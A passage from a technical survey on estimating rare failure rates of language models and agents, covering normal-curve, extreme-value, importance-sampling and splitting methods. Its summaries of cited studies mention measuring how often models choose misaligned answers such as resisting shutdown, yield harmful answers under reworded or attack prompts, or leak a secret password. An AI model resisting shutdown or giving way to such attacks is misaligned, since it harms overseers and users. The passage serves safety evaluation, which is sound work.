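4. Use the kernel estimates to find the probability of a value below each real summary, and convert those probabilities to a list η of standard normal values.
5. Multiply together the kernel densities at the real summaries, and multiply the result by |R|^(−1/2) exp(−½ ηᵀ(R⁻¹ − I)η), where |R| is the determinant of R and I is the identity matrix.

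The last factor, a Gaussian copula, accounts for the dependence between summaries. In the first step, an enormous value gets a narrow curve of its own and leaves the density elsewhere almost unchanged. The second step uses ranks, so the same value counts only as the largest in its column and can't distort the correlations much. This is why the method avoids the false peaks in the steel problem. It needed no more replicates than the standard method in these tests.

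Beyond the largest simulated value, however, the estimate consists almost entirely of the outer half of one narrow normal curve with weight 1/n. In a separate test with heavy-tailed data, An and colleagues found that the real value was sometimes so far beyond every simulated one that the computed likelihood was zero. They point out that this does little harm to a random walk, which rejects the proposed setting. But someone who used the same density to estimate the probability of a failure would conclude that the failure was impossible.

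The copula also keeps the weakness of the joint normal distribution for simultaneous extremes.

### The extended saddlepoint approximation

Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *An Extended Empirical Saddlepoint Approximation for Intractable Likelihoods*, took a different approach, which builds on the reweighting that Cramér used. With a single summary and simulated values s₁ to s_m, it starts from the function

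K(λ) = log[(1/m) Σ exp(λs_i)].

The program gives each simulated value s_i a weight proportional to exp(λs_i) and adjusts λ until the weighted average equals the real summary s. It then estimates the density as exp(K(λ) − λs) / √(2πv), where K(λ) is the log of the average of exp(λs_i) and v is the weighted variance. This estimate fits skewed distributions well in the centre. But a weighted average of the simulated values cannot exceed the largest of them, so no λ satisfies the equation when s is larger than all of them.

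Fasiolo and colleagues therefore replace K(λ) with a mixture, gK(λ) + (1 − g)(λm̂ + ½λ²σ̂²), where m̂ and σ̂ are the simulated mean and standard deviation. The second part is K for a normal distribution. The weight g is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 as s moves away from it, so the estimate gradually turns into the normal curve. A tuning number γ controls how quickly this happens, and the user chooses the γ that best predicts simulations held back from the fit.

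The saddlepoint method was tested on 24 data sets from a forest simulator, with six summaries deliberately transformed to be far from normal. The true death rate of one group of trees was 0.0050. Estimates averaged 0.0093 with the normal curve and 0.0061 with the saddlepoint version, which reduced the typical error from 0.0065 to 0.0016. In the boom-and-bust example, it reduced the typical error in the arrival rate from 0.073 to 0.044, which is still almost as large as the true rate of 0.05.

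An and colleagues found smaller benefits. The saddlepoint version was little better than the normal curve on the distorted time series, even with 5,000 replicates. It also failed on the queue and accepted bad settings in the steel problem.

To see how these methods behave beyond the range of the simulated data, suppose a summary follows an exponential distribution, which is skewed but not strictly heavy-tailed. Suppose the largest of 1,000 simulated values lies a typical 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the probability of a value more than eight standard deviations above the mean, with γ = 0.005, the value Fasiolo and colleagues chose in a ten-dimensional exponential example.

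| Distribution | Probability beyond eight standard deviations |
|---|---|
| True exponential | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| Extended saddlepoint | about 10^-12 |
| Normal curve | 6 × 10^-16 |
| Kernel density estimate | 3 × 10^-19 |

The kernel estimate is worse than the normal curve here, although it did better than the saddlepoint version in the tests by An and colleagues. Its kernels are less than a fifth of a standard deviation wide, so its tail falls almost to zero just past the most extreme simulated value. The saddlepoint version is better than the normal curve, but its estimate is still too low by a factor of about a hundred million.

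*A general framework for computation and estimation using the saddlepoint approximation* (Oketch, Fewster and Goodman, 2026) provides software for saddlepoint estimation, including a check on how far the parameter estimates differ from exact ones. The software is for models whose moment generating function, the exact counterpart of the average inside K(λ), has a known formula, and an agent simulator has no such formula.

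### Neural networks and the tails they inherit

A neural network can also learn the distribution of the summaries from simulations. A normalising flow, a common design, draws a value z from a normal distribution and passes it through a learned function T. Many flows use functions whose slope never exceeds some limit L. T(z) can then exceed T(0) by more than x only if z is more than x/L from zero, so the tail of the output is no heavier than that of a normal curve stretched by a factor of L, however well the network fits the centre.

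Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, add a final step that can produce heavy tails. Leaving aside its location and scale settings, it turns a positive value z into

(u^(−λ) − 1)/λ,

where u is the probability that a standard normal value lies further from zero than z, and λ sets the weight of the tail. With λ = 1/3, an input of 3 becomes 18.5 and an input of 4.75 becomes 234. Earlier designs instead fed heavy-tailed values into the network at the start, which makes training difficult. In one test, a network had to predict a number from 100 heavy-tailed inputs, only one of which mattered. Its typical squared error was 336, when a perfect predictor would have scored about 1.

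Hickling and Prangle compared several flows on artificial data with up to 50 dimensions. The tails followed Student's t distribution with 0.5 to 30 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). All the flows scored about the same with 30 degrees of freedom, but with one, ordinary flows failed to train reliably and the new design did best or nearly so. On daily returns for up to 300 American stocks, the new design did best when the user estimated the tail weights beforehand.

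These comparisons scored models by the average negative log density of held-out data, which depends mostly on typical values. On 50-dimensional data with two degrees of freedom, where the true variance is infinite, the ordinary flow scored 2.02 and the new design 1.98 (lower is better). A model with the wrong kind of tail can therefore score almost as well as one with the right kind. Hickling and Prangle suggest using their design to estimate likelihoods from simulations, but their experiments do not include this.

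### A method that scores the tail directly

*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) tests estimates of the tail. Its method, SS-GEN, fits a model directly to observed extremes rather than using synthetic likelihood. It describes each observation, such as a list of losses, by its size R and its direction (the proportions between the losses). For heavy tails, it assumes that sizes above a high threshold t follow a power law, so the probability that R exceeds r, given that R exceeds t, is (t/r)^s. A neural network learns the directions from the observations with sizes above t, and the sizes come from the power law.

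Gupta and Deo prove that if the tail has a stable shape at all high levels, the ratio of the estimated to the true probability of a rare event approaches 1 as the event becomes rarer. The threshold has to rise too, but more slowly than the level that defines the event. The proof also assumes that the exponent s and the distribution of directions are known, but in practice the user has to estimate both. For a class of lighter tails that includes the normal, they prove only that the ratio of the logarithms of these probabilities approaches 1. This is a much weaker guarantee, since the logarithms of one in a million and four in a million differ by only 10%.

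Their experiments cover only heavy tails. From 1,000 observations in ten dimensions, they estimated the loss exceeded once in 1,000 times. The true value was 11.9, the median estimate was 13.0, and 95% of estimates fell between 9.1 and 18.1. Very roughly, this means they would estimate the probability of a loss above 11.9 at between half and three times its true value. They trained the network only once, so the range doesn't include differences between training runs.

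These are good results for so little data, but 1,000 observations contain one such loss on average, so the test barely extrapolates. A one-in-a-million failure would be a thousand times rarer. Gupta and Deo also warn that the method may fail if different mechanisms produce extremes at different levels. This could well happen with an agent's severity scores if, for example, most damage came from careless deletions but the worst came from leaked passwords.

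### Accurate parameters and accurate tails

The synthetic-likelihood studies above measure the overlap between posteriors, the errors in parameter estimates, or the efficiency of the random walk. None of them compares an estimated tail probability with the true one. A method can do well on all the measures they use and still estimate a failure rate inaccurately.

One reason is that the scores are imprecise. In the time-series test, the average distance from the true posterior was 0.07 even when the normal assumption was exactly right, presumably because of sampling noise. A test this noisy cannot detect an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the posterior, but an error that small would be enough to distort the failure rate in the example with ten malformed tool responses.

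A tail probability can also be far more sensitive to a parameter than the toad model suggests. The steel model has a shape parameter ξ and a scale parameter σ, and the chance that a particle is more than x above the size threshold is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). When x is 20σ, this probability is about one in 59,000 if ξ is 0.1 and one in 3,125 if ξ is 0.2. Two posteriors centred on those values could overlap heavily and still imply failure rates that differ by a factor of almost 20.

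A direct test would be easy to add to such studies. The experimenter would generate many data sets at known parameter values, compute a posterior from each, and average the probability of a very large particle over that posterior. The experimenter could then compare each average with the true probability without further simulation, because the steel model has a formula for that probability.

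## Normal and extreme-value forecasts tested on language models

Two groups of researchers have fitted normal curves to ordinary language-model results, used the curves to estimate rare probabilities, and compared the estimates with the true values. Both tests are examples of tail reading, and neither uses synthetic likelihood. The normal curve did poorly in both. In the earlier test, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), it was barely better than giving the same answer every time. Jones and colleagues found that it usually underestimated the risk, and that a method using only the ten highest scores was more accurate. Later work found that the ten-score method can also fail badly, especially when the test set lacks a rare kind of input.

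### Scoring queries that produced no failure

Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives this probability exactly, even if the model would almost never write the sentence.

They turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

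ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a billion has a score of −3.03, 10% has a score of −0.83, and 50% has a score of 0.37. The first logarithm spreads out the tiny probabilities. The second removes the ceiling at p = 1, so every score, however high, corresponds to a valid probability.

The normal method takes the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and reads rare values off the resulting curve. (Jones and colleagues call it log-normal, because it implies that −log p has a log-normal distribution.) The rival method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

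log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

It fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative.

Suppose that one query in 100 scores above −1.84 (an elicitation probability of 0.19%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.34 (2.2%). The score threshold rises by 0.5 when queries become ten times rarer. If this linear trend continues, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, and one in a million has a probability above 43%.

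### Results on misuse and misaligned actions

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Using four Claude models, Jones and colleagues fitted both methods to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast three quantities for 10,000 to 90,000 others, the deployment queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of them whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure.

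A second experiment used 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown. The 100,000 queries were system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of ten.

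| Forecast | Normal curve | Line through ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 3.3 to 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 4.10 | 1.05 |

The normal curve underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 34% for the line. On single multiple-choice questions, the normal curve's forecasts were too low about 90% of the time, and the line's about 24%. A developer relying on the normal curve would therefore usually think the model safer than it was.

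The normal curve's errors were also systematic. When Jones and colleagues averaged the misuse frequency forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the line's error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, because much of it was noise that cancelled out. The normal curve's error only fell from 3.66 to 3.45. It also rose with more data, from 3.3 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000. The larger sets posed a harder problem, because the experiment included only behaviours rarer than one in the number of evaluation queries, but the line's error still fell slightly.

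The line was not always much better than the normal curve. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the errors for worst-query risk in the misuse experiment were nearly equal, at 2.10 for the normal curve and 2.15 for the line. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth, which barely counts as a tail. The methods were also close when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions into one number, such as their mean. The average absolute error in the highest probability was then 0.06 for the normal curve and 0.07 for the line, although on the logarithmic scale the line was still ahead, by 0.10 to 0.14. Combining ten answers may have made the scores more nearly normal. Even so, the normal curve's forecasts were too low 80% of the time.

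Even the better method was often far off. Jones and colleagues report that its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time (coincidentally, the normal curve underestimated 72% of the time). The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

### Why the frequency errors were so large

The normal curve was off by a factor of about 250 for the worst query in the misuse experiment and by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 for the behaviour frequency. Moderate errors in the forecast scores can cause very large errors in the frequencies because the fitted tail is steep.

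A normal curve fitted to the invented scores might have mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5. This curve agrees with the true distribution at the one-in-100 point, but beyond that the true tail follows the straight line. The true elicitation probability exceeded by one query in 10,000 is 10%, while the normal curve puts it at 4.4%, which is too low by a factor of about two. The error is larger for the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above 10%. The normal curve gives one in 132,000 instead of one in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of 13.

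The discrepancy grows quickly. At the one-in-a-million point, the normal forecast is 15%, within a factor of three of the true elicitation probability of 43%. But the normal curve underestimates the number of queries that exceed 43% by a factor of about 8,000.

The opposite mistake produces a much smaller error in this example. If the scores were normal, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points would overestimate the frequency of a one-in-a-million score by a factor of about seven. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the tail therefore has good reason to prefer the line, at least if underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

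### An earlier test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler event. They fed random text to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next word. The model's choice was deterministic, so each input either produced the token or did not. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and lists of Spanish words, and for each kind chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

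A model assigns every token a number called a logit and picks the token with the highest one. The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and computes the probability that the gap reaches zero. For tokens this rare, the normal curve would have to be accurate between 4.3 and 6 standard deviations from the mean.

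The normal forecast scored only slightly better than the best constant guess, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted its formula with four parameters fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected for favouring them. The search probably explains much of the difference, because examples of the rare event show which inputs cause it, while the mean and spread of ordinary gaps contain very little information about that.

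A second extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, ranked between the two. It splits the model's final internal state, a list of numbers called activations, into two parts uncorrelated across the samples. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these artificial states that would produce the token. The method does not require normal activations, but it treats the uncorrelated parts as independent, which would follow if they were jointly normal and may be false otherwise.

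Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested three of these methods on the same models and tokens. They object that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned zero. The decomposition method never returned zero but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. The ranking of these two methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

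Parulekar and Liu also tested the normal assumption inside a new method, which moves a set of simulated activations step by step towards the region that produces the token. A fitted distribution keeps the activations realistic. When that distribution was normal, the error score during tuning was typically about five times as high as with a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. Even the t distribution led to some severe underestimates, which they attribute to a mismatch in the tail.

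A normal distribution avoids this problem when the researcher chooses it instead of fitting it. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) draws a random value from a normal distribution and converts it into a prompt, so the starting values are normal by construction. But the resulting probability applies only to the generated prompts, which may not resemble what users type.

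Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be practically impossible to reverse, no search would find an input that produces a particular code. But the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They also acknowledge that single tokens are a poor stand-in for the failures people worry about, which involve long outputs or actions in the world.

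### Extreme value theory and its own errors

The line through the ten highest scores comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, converges to a distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The Gumbel type arises from tails that eventually shrink faster than any power law, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions. The Fréchet type arises from power-law tails, and the reversed Weibull type from many distributions with an upper limit.

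A related theorem covers all the values above a high threshold. Their excesses over the threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which also described the particle sizes in the steel model. Its shape parameter ξ is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail, and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Jones and colleagues' straight line is the case ξ = 0. No theorem guarantees that language-model scores have an exponential tail, and Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by analogy with how models improve as training grows.

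Estimating ξ instead of assuming it requires a lot of data. As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out, these methods use only the few most extreme observations, so the effective sample is much smaller than the full one. With 2,000 scores and a threshold at the top 5%, 100 values lie above the threshold. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error of its estimate is then 0.1. For a level that one score in a million really exceeds, a fitted distribution with the correct scale and an estimated ξ of 0.1 gives a probability of one in 30,000. With an estimated ξ of −0.1, it gives a probability of zero.

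Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran into this problem with those sample sizes. Zhou scored four models' replies for toxicity and tested whether the shape of the tail differed between models or changed when noise was added to a model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts, noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

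Those high values were misleading because the toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many of the worst replies scored just below that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale with no upper limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, so the tails no longer looked heavy. One pair of models still seemed to differ when the threshold was the top 3%, but not at the other four thresholds. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ requires at least 1,570 values above the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%.

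Fixing ξ at zero avoids this difficulty but leaves the slope of the line uncertain. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the most efficient estimate from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. Extrapolating from one in 1,000 to one in a million turns an error of that size into a factor of about ten in the estimated frequency.

### Inputs that the test set lacks

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the error in the ten-score forecast of the worst query into three parts, which come from random noise, a tail that curves away from the line, and rare inputs that appear in deployment but not in the test.

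The noise usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in M + 1 would exceed the highest of M test scores, but on a logarithmic scale that score is on average rarer. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply, which may be why Jones and colleagues' line overestimated more often than it underestimated. A different rule for estimating how rare each score is removes the average bias but not the noise.

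A missing kind of input has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen and Gemma families without further training. When they fit the line to 44 prompts, each model's typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

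On other scores, such as the length of a reply or its rated toxicity, the forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum think this happened because these scores have an upper limit and the line continues past it. For a score based on the probability of harmful words, the average error went from a large underestimate with 1,000 test prompts to a large overestimate with 25,000. A developer could not fix such errors by adding a constant safety margin.

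The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so its forecasts can be less accurate when use changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity while their highest scores differ by any amount. For example, if two requests in a million are of a new and dangerous kind, they barely affect any overall comparison, but a million requests will probably include at least one. In an experiment where users tried to extract a secret password from a model, fitting the line only to the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the squared error.

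If scores above any high level are at most ρ times as common in real use as in the test, the developer can partly correct for the difference by forecasting as if the deployment were ρ times as large. The developer still has to find a believable value of ρ.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, and only on kinds of attack that the training could sample.

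### Multi-step agents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of these forecasts on language-model agents that take many actions. Jones and colleagues tested for misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, and they warn that a model may behave differently in open-ended situations.

The closest test uses Schwarzer and Niekum's small simulated world, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of them, while 1,920 deployment layouts will include about three, so the forecast was usually too low, as they intended. Training the agent for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training it simply to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The agent is a small neural network, and its world is simple enough for a program to compute each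 layout's risk score exactly.

Nobody can do that for an agent that edits files and calls tools. The developer would have to run each job many times and count the failures, which removes much of the method's appeal. If an agent fails at a job once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will produce no failures 99% of the time. The estimated elicitation probability is then zero, and its score is minus infinity. To fit a line through ten scores, the developer needs at least ten jobs that the agent has failed at least once in testing. Running 1,000 jobs 100 times each would take 100,000 episodes, and the developer might still not find ten such jobs.

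Jones and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale when they counted successful attempts to obtain dangerous instructions from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, but couldn't fit the normal curve because too many queries had no successes. They could still fit the line, because it uses only the highest scores. Its error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest value in the evaluation set. But those behaviours were common enough to appear within a few hundred samples. For rarer ones, the developer needs a way to measure each query's probability with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling for this before extrapolating to unseen queries.

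## Sampling methods that produce rare failures more often

If developers can make an agent's failures common enough to count, they don't have to guess the shape of the distribution's tail. Importance sampling does this by drawing samples from an altered model that fails more often, while splitting keeps the original model and approaches the rare event in stages. On small language models, importance sampling has given useful estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. But it can greatly underestimate a failure rate, and the error may not be apparent from the sample.

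### Reweighting outputs from an altered model

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces a complete output y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let F(y) be 1 if y contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(y) F(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × F(y),

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The second sum is the average of w(y)F(y) over outputs of the altered model, where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. A developer can therefore draw N outputs from the altered model and compute

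p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(y_i) F(y_i).

Each term has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original model can. The weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, so it is easy to compute with access to both models' token probabilities.

Suppose an agent can fail by deleting a database or publishing a password, and each failure can happen in only one way. The table gives the probability of each failure for the agent and two altered models.

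| | Original model | Altered model A | Altered model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deleting the database | 2 in a million | 5% | 24.99% |
| Chance of publishing the password | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.01% |
| Weight of a deletion | | 0.00004 | 0.000008 |
| Weight of a published password | | 0.00004 | 0.08 |

The true failure rate is 10 in a million. With model A, a test of 100 episodes contains about 25 failures. If it contains 27, the estimate is 27 × 0.00004 / 100, or 10.8 in a million. The typical error is 17%, and plain Monte Carlo would need 3.3 million episodes to match it.

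### Why the estimate is often too low

Publishing the password accounts for 80% of the original agent's failures. Model B fails as often as model A but almost never in this way. In 99% of tests with 100 episodes, the developer sees only deletions and estimates a failure rate of about 2 in a million, which is five times too low. In the other 1%, a single published password pushes the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The average over all tests is still correct, but that doesn't help much if the developer runs only one. Most tests would also look reliable, with about 25 failures of equal weight and an apparent error of 17%, even though the true relative error is 800%.

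Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the altered model's failure rate, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1 − r + D) / (rN),

where D measures how far the altered model's mix of failures differs from the original's. D is zero for model A and about 1,600 for model B. The best possible altered model would always fail and would keep the original mix exactly. Every weight would then equal p, and one sample would give the right answer, but nobody could build such a model without already knowing p.

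The weights can also have a heavy tail when there are many slightly different failures. Suppose that, among failing outputs, the logarithm of the ratio at each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 900 tokens, the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3. About half of the average weight comes from the largest 0.13% of weights, and a sample of 100 failures has an 87% chance of including none of them. The developer would need about 8,100 times as many samples as with equal weights, compared with 2.7 times for outputs of 100 tokens. A normal error bar around the average weight would mislead for the same reason that a normal curve does for heavy-tailed severity scores.

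### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, uses a severity score and a series of rising thresholds c₁, c₂ and so on up to the failure threshold. It writes the failure rate as a product:

p = P(score > c₁) × P(score > c₂, given score > c₁) × …

If each factor is about 0.1, six of them make one in a million. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Run 1,000 episodes and set c₁ so that the top 100 exceed it.
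2. Starting from those 100, generate a new set of 1,000 episodes that all exceed c₁. A common way is to change part of an episode at random and keep the change only if the score stays above c₁.
3. Set c₂ so that a tenth of the new set exceeds it, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level.
4. Multiply the fractions from all the stages.

With six stages of 1,000 independent episodes, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 19 million episodes for the same precision. In practice, the six-stage estimate has a larger error because episodes that began as copies of one another are not independent.

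Splitting requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it needs a score that rises before the failure happens. If the score is the number of megabytes deleted, the first stage will discard an episode in which the agent is about to delete a tiny file of passwords.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from examples. The learned score measures how closely a network's internal representation of an input resembles its representations of known failures. On slightly altered images of handwritten digits, a classifier was wrong 0.40% of the time on average, but ordinary splitting estimated 0.96%. The average error of SCARCE's estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller.

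Wang and colleagues also estimated how often users would obtain harmful replies from a chatbot, with an average error of 2.6%. This test was easier than it sounds because they measured a common event, the success rate of deliberate attacks, and made it rare by multiplying it by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The method also needs labelled examples to correct its estimates, and when those came from a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42%. If its assumptions hold, a theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that splitting overestimates by no more than a factor of 20. The theorem sets no limit on underestimates, which are more dangerous when deciding on release.

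Dorman and colleagues also change outputs piece by piece, but they use a random walk biased towards high scores and then correct for the bias. They estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, would write text that is hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could reach. They call their score distributions "strongly non-Gaussian", so estimating the tail from a normal curve would probably have been inaccurate. Some of their estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the walk, so those are best read as orders of magnitude.

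A walk like this can miss a failure. Yang and colleagues tried it on five events with known probabilities, without tuning it for each one. For an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000, its estimate was within 3% of the true value. For the three events with probabilities below two in a million, it found no examples and estimated their probabilities as zero. The standard check is whether several walks agree, but they can also agree when they have all missed the same failure.

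### From simulated robots to language models

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used importance sampling to test agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. They left the agent unchanged but more often sampled starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, that a neural network predicted were dangerous. The network was trained on records of earlier, less reliable versions of the agent. The estimate of the failure rate has the least variance when the tester scales each condition's original sampling probability in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. For example, a condition with a 1% chance of failure is oversampled ten times as much as one with a 0.01% chance.

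The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues found a fall after about 33 episodes, about 3,100 times sooner than random testing, and a car crash 198 times sooner. These figures are for finding one failure, which is easier than estimating a rate. The approach also depends on the final agent's failures being related to those of its predecessors. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct the tests to the wrong places.

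A tester can alter a language model itself as well as the choice of inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always output the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

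They then altered each model to give harmful answers more often and reweighted the results. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10^-4. They found similar reductions in sample count for two other failures, flattery and invented facts, especially when the failure was rare.

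This comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below 10^-4, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. That would exclude about 90% of requests whose true probability of a harmful answer is 10^-5, and the reference values for the rest would be at least ten times too high.

The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 25 rewordings, the average probability would be at least 0.76%, even if the other 24 never produced a harmful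 answer. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate over a whole distribution of use.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In their main events, a given token appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to that token, even when it picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every ordinary output. With about a million outputs, the reference for one event with a probability of 4 in a billion had a standard error of 0.74%. The importance-sampling estimates did not use this shortcut, which would not exist for most agent failures.

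They also had to choose a measure of error that unstable weights would not distort. Average squared relative error is a poor choice because an estimate of zero scores only 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. A method that nearly always misses the failure can therefore look good until it draws a sample with an enormous weight. In their results, the event with the worst estimates showed the greatest improvement on this measure.

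Their alternative takes the absolute value of log₁₀(p̂/p) for each repeated estimate and reports the 95th percentile. A result of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. With model B in the invented example, the result would be about 0.8, which correctly shows a large and persistent error. However, the measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates, so it would not show that one test in 100 came out 80 times too high. It also requires the true probability, so developers can use it to test a method but not to find out how wrong a particular estimate is.

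The study covers 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples from the altered model, compared with about 92 million for plain Monte Carlo. Even counting the computation needed to make the altered model, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient for single-token events this rare on GPT-2. With only 128 samples, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10^-7 was typically a factor of 15.

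The savings were much smaller for harder events. When an output had to contain three given words, the largest saving in total computation was 35-fold if the order was fixed and 11-fold if it wasn't. For three-word events with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more, the method took more computation than plain Monte Carlo. It needed about four times as many samples for Gemma-2 as for GPT-2 on comparable events. An agent failure that requires several actions resembles the three-word events more than the single-token ones, so a developer should probably not expect an 800-fold saving.

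### Evidence that missed failures matter

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on missed failures. It estimates how often an 8-billion-parameter model writes insecure code before and after training meant to prevent it. In one task, the model should compare two secret codes without revealing anything through how long the comparison takes.

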